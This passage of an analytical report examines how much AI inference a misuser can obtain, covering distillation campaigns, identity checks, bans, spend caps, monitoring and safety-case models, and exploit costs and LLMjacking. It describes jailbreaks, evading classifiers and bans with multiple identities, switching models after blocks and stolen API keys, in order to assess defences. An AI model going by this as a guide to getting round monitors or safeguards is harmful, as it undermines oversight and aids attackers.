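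Two disclosures followed in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which draws on Bloomberg, gives 5,380 accounts and more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot over the same months. The last column of the table is the number of exchanges divided by the number of accounts, which for Moonshot's second campaign is accurate only if those accounts carried all of the traffic.

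| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three developers, disclosed in February | 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot's part of that total | 3.4 million | hundreds | at least 3,400 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 5,380 | about 4,300 |
| Alibaba, on its peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 in one day |

Alibaba's accounts used more inference on an average day than the accounts in the February disclosure did in total. So the number of accounts is a poor guide to the amount of inference, and a provider that halves the number may achieve little if each remaining account can be used more.

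In the February disclosure, Anthropic said it had already strengthened verification for several types of account. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba, which came months later, generated more than nine times as many exchanges as the three earlier ones combined. The stronger checks did not stop misusers from getting access, though nobody knows how large the campaign would have been without them, and Anthropic may also have become better at finding such traffic. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CNBC that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. He thought stopping them completely would be very hard, but that slowing them down was worth the effort. According to the same article, OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts.

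In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated, from early evidence, that new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, the text Claude writes out as it reasons before answering. Rival developers most want to train on that reasoning, but someone who wants a working exploit can use the final answer and needs the reasoning much less. The reduction therefore shouldn't be applied to a misuser's inference budget.

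Some of the October measures would affect both. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists account bans, usage caps and billing for blocked queries, as well as a classifier (a program that sorts requests) to block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. Even one trillion tokens is enough for 20,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each.

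### How far this carries over to a lone misuser

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the accusations. Adevărul adds that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment. Anthropic itself attributed the February campaigns, using technical evidence such as internet addresses and request data, with some corroboration from other companies.

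For an assessment of misuse, the fact that somebody ran thousands of accounts at once matters much more than whether Anthropic named the right company. A provider can also count accounts in its own records more reliably than it can identify who was behind them. Still, the count could be too high if Anthropic included a reseller's unrelated customers, or too low because it covers only the accounts Anthropic noticed.

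These companies had large budgets and a commercial reason to collect millions of answers, whereas a lone misuser could not build a network of 20,000 accounts and would have no use for one. But a lone misuser may not have to build anything, since a reseller's customers share its accounts. The unrelated requests in the network that Anthropic described suggest that other people were already buying access this way. A rule of one account per person restricts the reseller rather than such a buyer, and the reseller can spread the effort of evading it across all its customers.

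A cautious misuser might prefer one account of their own to a share in a reseller's ten thousand accounts, because the reseller sees their requests and might sell the logs. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of third parties' conversations, and Anthropic accuses another Chinese company, SenseTime, of training on Claude transcripts from data vendors. The misuser could also lose access suddenly if the provider finds the reseller's network.

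Real cases suggest that individuals don't need many accounts to do serious damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Some used other customers' accounts through stolen API keys, in one case for about three weeks. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they show what individuals can do but not how many succeed.

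The benefit of a few extra accounts depends on how often the model succeeds. The next table assumes that each account stays at Anthropic's $500 cap, that Anthropic bans none of them within the month, and that runs succeed or fail independently. Each run costs $24.70, the earlier estimate for a 50-million-token run on Opus 5.5, so the cap allows 20 runs per account.

| Accounts | Spending | Runs | Chance of a success if 5% of runs work | If 1% work | If 0.1% work |
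|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | $1,500 | 60 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 20 | $10,000 | 400 | nearly 100% | 98% | 33% |
| 100 | $50,000 | 2,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

When 5% of runs succeed, a misuser strictly limited to one account still has a better than even chance of success. When 1% succeed, the same limit cuts the chance for a misuser with $10,000 from near certainty to less than one in five. Verification therefore protects best against tasks that a model can only just do. As models improve, a task moves from the right of the table to the left, and verification protects less against it.

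None of this helps much at OpenAI, where a misuser can spend the whole $10,000 through their first account. The identity check there can only help by making it hard for a banned person to come back.

### An identity-checked endpoint for biology

The most detailed version of that idea is *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wrote when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current. Redwood assumes that developers cannot make models refuse reliably, because people keep finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it not to do). It also assumes that a would-be bioterrorist would need at least hundreds of answers from the model, the equivalent of many hours of expert advice.

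The developer would first remove sensitive biology, especially virology and synthetic biology, from the training data of its main model. Customers who need that knowledge would use a second model through a separate API endpoint with its own rules. To get access, they would submit something like a passport, which would make it hard to hold more than one account and would let the police find a culprit. Use would cost perhaps five times as much. Several AI monitors would examine the traffic, and human experts would read the most suspicious 1% or so. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the developer would ban the person permanently and refer them to the FBI.

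The higher price would pay for the audits and encourage people to use the ordinary model where they can. It would hardly deter a terrorist, because a hundred replies of 2,000 tokens cost $4 at Opus 5.5's output price and would cost only $20 at five times that price.

Retrying a task helps a misuser succeed, but each harmful query also gives the developer another chance to catch them. If monitors and auditors have only a 5% chance of catching each harmful query, they have a 99.4% chance of catching a misuser at least once in 100 queries. Even with this low detection rate, the developer can therefore stop nearly everyone who sends that many, provided that it catches them before they finish and that one catch ends the project.

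Identity matters for the last condition because a banned person who can return under another name and resume where they stopped can be caught several times and still continue. The table extends Redwood's example to a misuser with several identities, each banned the first time it is caught.

| Identities available | Chance of completing 100 queries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 6 | 62% |

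If accounts were easy to replace, the same monitor would be little more than a nuisance. The chance of being caught also depends heavily on the number of queries. Redwood considers whether a few very good answers, somewhere between 1 and 30, would be enough. The chance of being caught falls to 79% at 30 queries and 40% at 10. Redwood thinks so few answers probably don't help a bioterrorist much, but acknowledges that its argument may depend on this.

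Many people might also try. If 200 people each made 100 queries, about one of them would be expected to get through. Redwood proposes that the developer commit in advance to shutting the endpoint or making the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the developer's models.

For hacking, Redwood does not think a separate endpoint would work, because the main model needs the programming skills that an attacker would use. It accepts that identity checks may be impossible on the main API, but proposes that the developer estimate the total damage from misuse and require the checks if the damage grows too large. It can tolerate more misuse in hacking because 100,000 criminal queries might cause less harm than a few hundred in biology. Daybreak now provides something close to the separate endpoint for the most permissive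 cyber models, while Astra remains on general sale. Redwood says its approach does nothing about models whose weights anyone can download.

### Objections to identity checks

Some customers object to handing over their documents. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer complains that biometric data could be sold if a verification company goes bankrupt, or stolen by hackers. Anthropic's arrangement partly addresses this worry. Its contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems, and neither company may use them to train Anthropic's models. A breach at Persona would still expose the images.

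Verification also shuts out people with honest purposes. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* reports that the system accepted a user's document as genuine, then refused them access without giving a reason or allowing a second attempt. OpenAI confirms that its staff cannot override or explain a result. In *Unable to use API, phone number reached max uses*, a customer who had changed jobs could not create a key for a new employer because earlier accounts had used up the three verifications allowed on their phone number. These are individual complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI also excludes some people deliberately by not offering Daybreak in every region. A provider that expects to lose honest customers has a reason to keep its strictest checks for a few capabilities, which leaves it easier for a misuser to hold many ordinary accounts.

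Stolen identities are the most direct threat to the scheme. A document check can show that a real person exists and, with a selfie, that somebody who looks like them took part, but not who will use the account afterwards. On the figures above, a misuser who obtains two extra identities raises their chance of completing 100 queries from 0.6% to 12%. They would still usually fail, and each time they were caught, investigators would have a name and an account history to start from.

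## How much has been used by the time a provider bans an account?

Everything an account produces before the provider closes it adds to the misuser's inference budget. A provider can block a single request, usually within seconds, but that leaves the account open. Closing the account usually takes longer, because a provider wants more evidence before it cuts off a paying customer.

### From a blocked request to a closed account

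*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might combine blocking requests with banning accounts. A classifier checks each request before it reaches the model, rejects it if it looks harmful and logs the incident. A second classifier checks the model's answer. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account. If the requests continue, the developer sends a warning and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a member of staff reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. After a block, the misuser has to spend some time rewording the request. A banned misuser may be able to replace the account, whereas a report to the authorities could end the whole project.

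OpenAI is unusual in giving a timescale for ending access. It began sorting requests by risk when it introduced GPT-5. According to its developer documentation, if an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, "usually seven days", OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

The delay makes sense for a business with thousands of its own customers, which needs time to find the one causing the trouble. The business can also attach a safety identifier, a fixed code for each end user, to every request. OpenAI can then hold back a suspicious user's answers while it runs more checks, or block only that user. But identifiers are optional, and a misuser who holds the API account directly has no reason to send one.

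The seven-day rule may not cover current models. In late November 2026 it named only GPT-5, although code samples in the same documentation used the much newer GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI says its criteria may change with new models, and that it currently blocks identifiers for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It also says it may block an account that breaks its safety policies, and mentions no waiting period, so it could act much sooner. Seven days is a useful example of a slow ban, but an assessor can't assume it applies to Astra, or to hacking on any model.

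### What a seven-day ban prevents

The most that an account can spend before a ban is

spending before the ban = the smaller of C and s × d

C is the monthly cap, s is the misuser's spending per day and d is the number of days until the provider closes the account. (If a new month begins in the meantime, C is two caps.)

An account running at full speed can reach its monthly spending cap within hours or days, so a ban on the seventh day comes after that month's allowance is spent and only blocks the next one. If Anthropic took seven days to ban a Start customer, who can spend $500 a month, the ban would reduce six months of potential spending from $3,000 to $500. A misuser with $10,000 to spend at OpenAI can spend it all within a day, so the ban would make no difference.

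Slow bans work better against misusers who spend slowly. Someone who spends $10 a day will have spent $70 before a seven-day ban, compared with $300 in a month and $1,800 in six months. A person who asks a few questions a day while working in a laboratory fits this pattern much better than someone running many hacking agents.

A provider could also count flagged requests instead of days. If a classifier flags a share q of a misuser's requests, independently of one another, and the provider closes the account at the kth flag, the misuser makes k / q requests on average before the ban. If the provider closes the account at the fifth flag and the classifier flags 1% of requests, the misuser makes about 500 requests, which cost about $31 at the earlier estimate for an agent on Opus 5.5. If the classifier flags only 0.01%, the average is 50,000 requests, and the misuser reaches the Start cap long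 before the ban. With a five-flag limit, the ban comes before the Start cap only if the classifier flags more than about one request in 1,600.

Counting flags also puts honest heavy users at risk of a ban. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 legitimate requests, a security company that sends 100,000 of them would collect ten flags and lose its account. A provider that warns customers and waits before banning them avoids many of these mistakes, but gives a real misuser more time.

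### Where blocked requests go

Blocking has no such delay, and it works equally well whether a misuser has $50 or $50,000. However, it only affects what the classifier covers. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely without interruption. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but the researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Misuse is also harder to detect when someone splits it into innocuous-looking requests.

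A misuser who is blocked on one model can also switch to another instead of stopping. One researcher, outside the countries Anthropic serves, spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The researcher still had plenty of inference, but each token was much less useful, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical.

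The alternative may not be a weaker model, though. Anthropic also found a platform for life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A block or ban by one provider therefore reduces a misuser's total inference budget by less than it reduces their use of that provider.

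### How evasion time changes the risk

To decide whether its safeguards are good enough, a developer needs to know how much they slow a misuser down and whether that delay is long enough to matter. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the delay with a red team, people the developer pays to try to get around its safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many of them each tester gets answered over time. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards).

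The developer tests bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. In the "main" evaluation, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score instead of closing their accounts. The size of the penalty comes from a "ban" evaluation, in which another team tries to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of methods that the team can't legally try.

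These measurements go into an uplift model, which estimates how much extra harm the AI assistant causes. The misuser in the model is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The paper calls this a misuse attempt, but "project" avoids confusion with a single run of a model. The model uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of projects a year, and D is the expected damage from each one that succeeds.
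- t is the time a misuser invests in a project, and f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how common projects of each length are.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that a project of length t succeeds with no AI assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with one that has them.
- r is the number of hazardous requests that the misuser has had answered so far.
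- Q is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per day when there are no safeguards.
- E(r) is the total time the misuser spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

The expected annual damage without an assistant, the damage with a safeguarded assistant, and the uplift U are then

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

The safeguard evaluation enters through one more equation:

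p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the misuser makes the same requests in the same order and has the same chance of success at the end, but needs E(r) more days. The safeguards reduce harm because some misusers give up before they finish the requests.

This example uses invented numbers. A hundred people a year start a project, each success causes $10 million of damage, and Q is three requests a day. In the main evaluation, getting round the safeguards takes four hours per request. The developer would also have banned an account after every 12 requests, and in the ban evaluation, replacing an account takes two days, which adds another four hours per request. The total is eight hours per request, or a third of a day, so E(r) = r/3.

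Ninety requests take 30 days without safeguards and 30 + 30 = 60 days with them. So a 60-day project with safeguards has the same chance of success as a 30-day project without them, which is 4% in the table below. If replacing an account took no time, E(r) would be r/6, and a 60-day project with safeguards would match a 40-day project without them.

| Days invested | Share of projects | No assistant | No safeguards | Safeguards, instant new accounts | Safeguards, two days lost per ban |
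|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 0.5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 60 | 20% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 120 | 10% | 6% | 19% | 13% | 10% |
| Average chance of success | | 1.35% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Expected damage a year | | $13.5 million | $67 million | $39 million | $25 million |

The assistant adds $53.5 million of expected damage a year without safeguards and $11.5 million with them. If the safeguards were in place but misusers could replace banned accounts instantly, it would add $25.5 million. In this example, the delay caused by bans therefore prevents more than half of the harm that the other safeguards leave.

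The paper's equation for R_none (equation 2) contains p_pre where it should have p_none. This must be a misprint, because the accompanying text describes a world in which the developer does not release the assistant. With the equation as printed, the example would give an uplift of minus $42 million, as though releasing the assistant prevented harm.

In the paper, E(r) is a random variable because some people find weaknesses faster than others, but the example gives everyone the same delay. If one misuser in ten instead had a universal jailbreak (a method that works on any request) and lost no time, the added damage would rise from $11.5 million to $15.7 million.

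### When extra requests help

The uplift model makes six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but think a developer can choose its numbers so that the errors overstate the risk. The most important assumption for an inference budget is the sixth, that novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would not gain much from more. In the example safety case, experts judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answered requests a day. Clymer and colleagues do not test this assumption.

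Three requests a day may be a reasonable assumption for someone who has to test each answer in a laboratory before asking the next question. It poorly describes a hacking agent, which can make hundreds of requests in a single run and benefits from further runs.

Suppose that each run on Astra has a 0.1% chance of achieving the misuser's goal, and that runs are independent. Three runs a day for 30 days give a 9% chance of at least one success. But at the earlier estimate of $86 a run, a novice with $30,000 could buy about 350 runs, and an ordinary OpenAI account would let them do so well within a month. That would raise the chance to about 30%, so a developer who assumed three runs a day would underestimate it by a factor of about three.

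How far the assumption fails depends on whether each run needs new work to get around the safeguards. If every run takes eight hours of evasion, 350 runs take about 117 days of nonstop work, and many people would give up before finishing. If one jailbreak works for every run, the misuser does that work once, and the remaining runs are limited only by money and the provider's caps.

The same assumption affects the value of fixing weaknesses quickly. The hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A misuser who benefits from only three answers a day gains little from a jailbreak that works for one day, but someone running 20 agents at once could use a Start customer's entire monthly allowance before the next retraining.

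Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the fixed number high enough to be an upper bound for the whole project, which would in principle correct the model. For an agent, that upper bound is roughly the misuser's budget divided by the cost of a run. A developer therefore still has to assume how much inference a misuser can buy, even when its safety argument is about how long it takes to evade safeguards.

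### Harm from a few requests

Other misusers need very little inference. Clymer and colleagues say their own argument is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. If there are many routes to that harm, experts will struggle to write test requests that represent them all. The harm may also happen before the developer can respond.

Their simulation shows how much the argument relies on misuse projects being slow. It starts with working safeguards, then introduces a universal jailbreak. With the example settings, about three months pass before the annual risk exceeds the developer's threshold, because novices need a long time to complete a project. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within a month would therefore act in time. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and the paper does not solve that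 problem.

Spend caps and bans don't help much against a misuser who needs only a few answers. Ten answers of ordinary length cost less than a dollar, and a misuser can collect them in minutes. The monitor in Redwood's example would miss most people who send so few queries. The developer has to block the answers or keep the knowledge out of the model.

In one case from Anthropic's September report, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help somebody who wanted to preserve or strengthen that gene's function. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. But if the request had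 been clearly dangerous, a ban the next day would have come too late to keep the customer from getting the draft.

### What providers have reported

The most detailed account of a single operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, making thousands of requests at its peak, several every second. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the ten days after detection.

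Anthropic does not give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. It says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Heavy use may therefore get an account banned sooner, even when it stays far below the rate limit. For example, ten requests a second would be only 15% of what Anthropic's Start tier allowed in December 2026.

The table adds cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Most of the periods are how long the activity lasted or how long Anthropic observed it, not how long detection took.

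| Case | Published period | Published volume |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | bans over the ten days after detection | thousands of requests at its peak |
| Political hacker using stolen API keys | a month | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 |
| Bird flu researcher | several weeks | thousands of messages |
| Reseller account used for the orthopoxvirus application | a matter of days | tens of thousands of messages |
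| Network of fraudulent dating apps | a two-week window | about 2.36 million messages |

Some of the damage took much less time than any of these periods. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group stole data in bulk from one software company within hours of first getting access. In another break-in, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A different group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A provider that waited seven days to close those accounts would have acted after the damage was done.

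A ban also does not always end an operation. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform, the operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The September report leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to detect, who may have used their accounts for much longer.

### Time to closure as a published figure

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Counts like these do not show how much inference each account used before it was banned, and they can rise either because misuse has grown or because detection has improved.

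A more useful figure would be the time to closure, measured from an account's first prohibited request until the provider closes the account. It has to be measured from the first request rather than the first flag, because otherwise an account that went undetected for a month and was closed an hour after being flagged would be recorded as taking an hour to close. After a ban, the provider can search its logs for the date of the first prohibited request.

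Reporting only the number of days before closure would still be misleading. Suppose a provider closes one account after an hour, when it has used $500 of inference, and another after 20 days, when it has used $5. The first account gave a misuser 100 times as much inference, though the second looks like the worse failure when judged by time. Providers could therefore publish the tokens or dollars used before closure alongside the time taken, with separate figures for hacking and biology. They should also include figures for the tenth of cases that took longest or used the most inference, since a determined misuser will try to be one of them.

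Such figures would still cover only the accounts the provider caught. To estimate how many it misses, a provider could have a red team open accounts on known dates and imitate different kinds of misuse, much as in the ban evaluation Clymer and colleagues propose. If the provider closed 60 of 100 test accounts within a month, the average for those 60 would be too optimistic for all 100.

The main argument against publishing these figures is that misusers would learn how long they have and how much they can use before a ban. A provider could reduce that risk by publishing rounded figures several months late, or by giving the detailed figures only to outside auditors. Until such figures are available, an assessor has little basis for assuming that a ban will come before an account reaches its monthly cap.

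## Does price hold a misuser back, and what if someone else pays?

If neither a ban nor a spend cap stops an account in time, a misuser can continue for as long as they can pay. A thief who wants a profit will stop once the attacks cost more than they bring in. Someone who wants to do harm for a cause gets no money back and has to stop when their savings run out. For a state, the cost would be negligible. But price restrains any of them only while they are spending their own money, and during 2026 a sizeable criminal market developed for AI access that other people pay for.

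### Attacks for profit

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, g the gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt. A profit-seeker keeps going as long as

p × g > c

Equivalently, the cost per success, c / p, must be less than g. A profit-seeker who is already making money doesn't need a large budget, because each success pays for more attempts.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues provide real numbers for this rule. In a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, they tested AI agents on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so an exploit's value is unusually easy to estimate. The team chose 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each, in a simulation that put no real money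 at risk.

The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. GPT-5 found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 together. So p was 2 in 2,849 (about 0.07%), g was $1,847, and

p × g = $1.30, compared with c = $1.22

The search made a profit of about 8 cents per contract, or $218 in total. A rise of more than 6.3% in the price of inference would have turned that into a loss. The profit would also have to cover the searcher's time and the risk of prison, so a real criminal might not have bothered.

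Two finds are too few to tell whether such searches are generally profitable. If GPT-5 had missed either flaw, the search would have lost money. But Xiao and colleagues used only simple filters to choose the contracts, and they regard their costs as a rough upper bound. If a better filter had removed half of the contracts and kept the two with flaws, the profit would have been $1,956. Profit also depends on timing. The more valuable exploit was worth about $2,500 when the team tested it, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak a few months earlier. A misuser would also face competition, since a real attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

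A profit-seeker with a small budget can run out of money before finding a flaw, even when the search is profitable on average. With $1,000, someone could buy about 820 of these runs, which would have a 44% chance of finding at least one flaw.

A price rise also wouldn't end all searches at once, because an attacker can apply the rule to each target separately and drop the least promising ones first. Someone hoping to exploit one of the most valuable targets would accept a much higher price. Xiao and colleagues also tested agents on contracts that thieves had already exploited. In one case, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million in simulated funds, enough to pay for nearly 2.9 million runs at $1.22 each. Among the more recent thefts in that test, two flaws accounted for 92% of the value.

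### What an attempt costs

Other offensive tasks are also cheap, at least when the agent doesn't have to search thousands of targets. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) measured how well agents could reproduce known flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. The average cost per case, including failures, was $4.70 in one configuration and $4.00 in another. In the first configuration, the most expensive success cost $14.30 and the most expensive failure $31.30. Stopping each run after an hour would have cut off only two successes in the first configuration and none in the second, so a misuser could save money this way and lose few successes.

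*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports even lower costs for finding and exploiting flaws in JavaScript packages. Its system cost an average of 8.9 cents per package to run, and 8.4 cents for the packages it managed to exploit. Spending on a package had no clear relationship with success, so a larger budget per target would probably not have helped much.

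The 8.4-cent figure leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, which can be most of the total. If Xiao and colleagues had counted only the two runs that found a flaw, their cost per find would have been about $1 instead of $1,738, assuming those runs cost about as much as the others. Anyone who uses a published cost per exploit in an assessment should therefore check that it includes failed attempts and that the agent had to look for its targets as a real attacker would.

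These tasks are also much smaller than a full attack on a corporate network. At the earlier estimate of $86 per 50-million-token run on GPT-6 Astra, $1,000 buys 11 runs. The same money pays for more than 200 of the Linux cases or about 11,000 of the JavaScript packages.

### How much money do misusers have?

For an ideological actor, the gain g doesn't come into the calculation. If they set aside B dollars for inference, they can make

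k = B / c

attempts. Doubling the price halves the number of attempts, but no price below B makes them give up altogether.

Published estimates of B differ a lot, even for people with similar skills. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks, gives a novice up to $1,000 and several weeks. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000. If each Astra run has a 0.1% chance of success, the poorer novice has about a 1% chance of at least one success and the richer one 29%. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which definition of a novice it uses.

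*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* equates its novice with a $1,000 budget to the lowest level, OC1. The highest level, OC5, is a state's top-priority operation, comparable to 1,000 leading experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

These levels are useful for ranking attackers, but they weren't meant as inference budgets. Nevo and colleagues were asking how well a developer has to protect its model weights from theft, and a later report from RAND applies the same five levels to the theft of research insights. The money in such an operation also has to pay for people, equipment and perhaps physical break-ins. Similarly, a novice with $30,000 who wants to make a biological weapon has to pay for laboratory supplies. An assessor therefore has to estimate what share of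 the purse goes on inference:

B = total purse × share spent on inference

There is little evidence about that share. For a hacker working alone with a laptop, it could be close to 100%.

For a state, the exact share hardly matters. Brown suggested that a state could easily spend $10 million, which would buy about 116,000 Astra runs, or 58,000 if OpenAI doubled its price. The state would probably run out of targets, or of staff to use the results, long before it ran out of money. A provider also can't raise the price only for misusers, so a price high enough to deter a state would drive away nearly all the provider's honest customers.

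### What happens when prices fall

A purse that stays the same buys more inference as prices fall. The number of runs is

runs = B / (price per token × tokens per run)

The next table shows what happens if the cost of an Astra run halves or falls to a tenth, assuming each run has a 0.1% chance of success and the whole budget goes to inference.

| Cost of a run | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of a success | Runs for $30,000 | Chance of a success |
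|---|---|---|---|---|
| $86 | 11 | 1% | 348 | 29% |
| $43 | 23 | 2% | 697 | 50% |
| $8.60 | 116 | 11% | 3,488 | 97% |

The price per token is easy to look up, but the cost of a run also depends on how many tokens it uses. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses twice as many tokens, the misuser pays the same for the run.

Evidence about the cost of a whole task is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by 70.2% in about six months, over four generations of Claude models. At a constant price per token, the same money would have bought a misuser about 3.4 times as many successful runs. (The chart's caption gives a fall of 65.8%, which would mean 2.9 times as many.) The figure covers only successful runs, so it leaves out any saving from newer models failing less often. It also covers only one developer's models and one type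 of attack.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the price trend for AI services in general. It multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens the model used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for quality. It estimated that its combined index of the price per completed task rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so it is unclear whether the price rose or fell. The main problem was that all the token counts date from July or August 2026, while two-thirds of the observations are for earlier months. The index also had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models with the lowest prices for their quality.

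The two results are compatible, because exploiting smart contracts could have become much cheaper while the cost of an average task stayed about the same. But even if the improvement that Xiao and colleagues measured continued for a full year, the number of tokens per exploit would fall only about elevenfold. Brown suggested that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year, which would be a ten-thousandfold fall in cost.

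Neither figure is a safe basis for projecting a misuser's budget. It would be better to measure the cost per success again whenever a cheaper model comes out, including on tasks that only the most expensive model could do before. Even if the best model costs as much as ever, a novice might become able to afford last year's best performance.

### When a victim pays

Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for breaking into a company's cloud account, or stealing its API key, to run AI models at the company's expense. If the tokens had been free, the smart-contract search would have made $3,694 instead of $218. A profit-seeker who doesn't pay for tokens can go after targets that would never earn back the API bill.

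A stolen account, like an account facing a ban, is useful until it reaches its cap or loses access. How much inference the misuser gets therefore depends on the victim's cap and how quickly somebody notices the theft, not on the misuser's own budget.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes its figures of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and as much as $1 million in total before the victim regained control. Other investigators give similar estimates. Tatur told CTech that losses average $50,000 to $100,000 a day per affected company. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a case from the security group Unit 42 in which the bill came to nearly $1 million.

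The next table converts some of these losses into 50-million-token runs on Astra, at $86 each. The thieves used various models, so the last column shows only how large the losses are compared with a misuser's needs.

| Case | Loss | Time | Equivalent in Astra runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst days reported by Google | over $100,000 | one day | over 1,160 |
| Three-person software company in Mexico | $82,314 | two days | about 960 |
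| Accounts that Tatur investigated | $500,000 | within 10 days | about 5,800 |
| Supplier of the resale service Jet Night | nearly $1 million | under eight hours | about 11,600 |

The Jet Night figures come from Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which reports that the thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models. If the whole bill built up in those eight hours, the thief spent roughly $2,000 a minute. A customer in Anthropic's Scale tier could spend only about $80 a minute on uncached input and output from Claude Opus 5.5. The victim had probably negotiated limits far above the published tiers, unless the thief combined several models or accounts.

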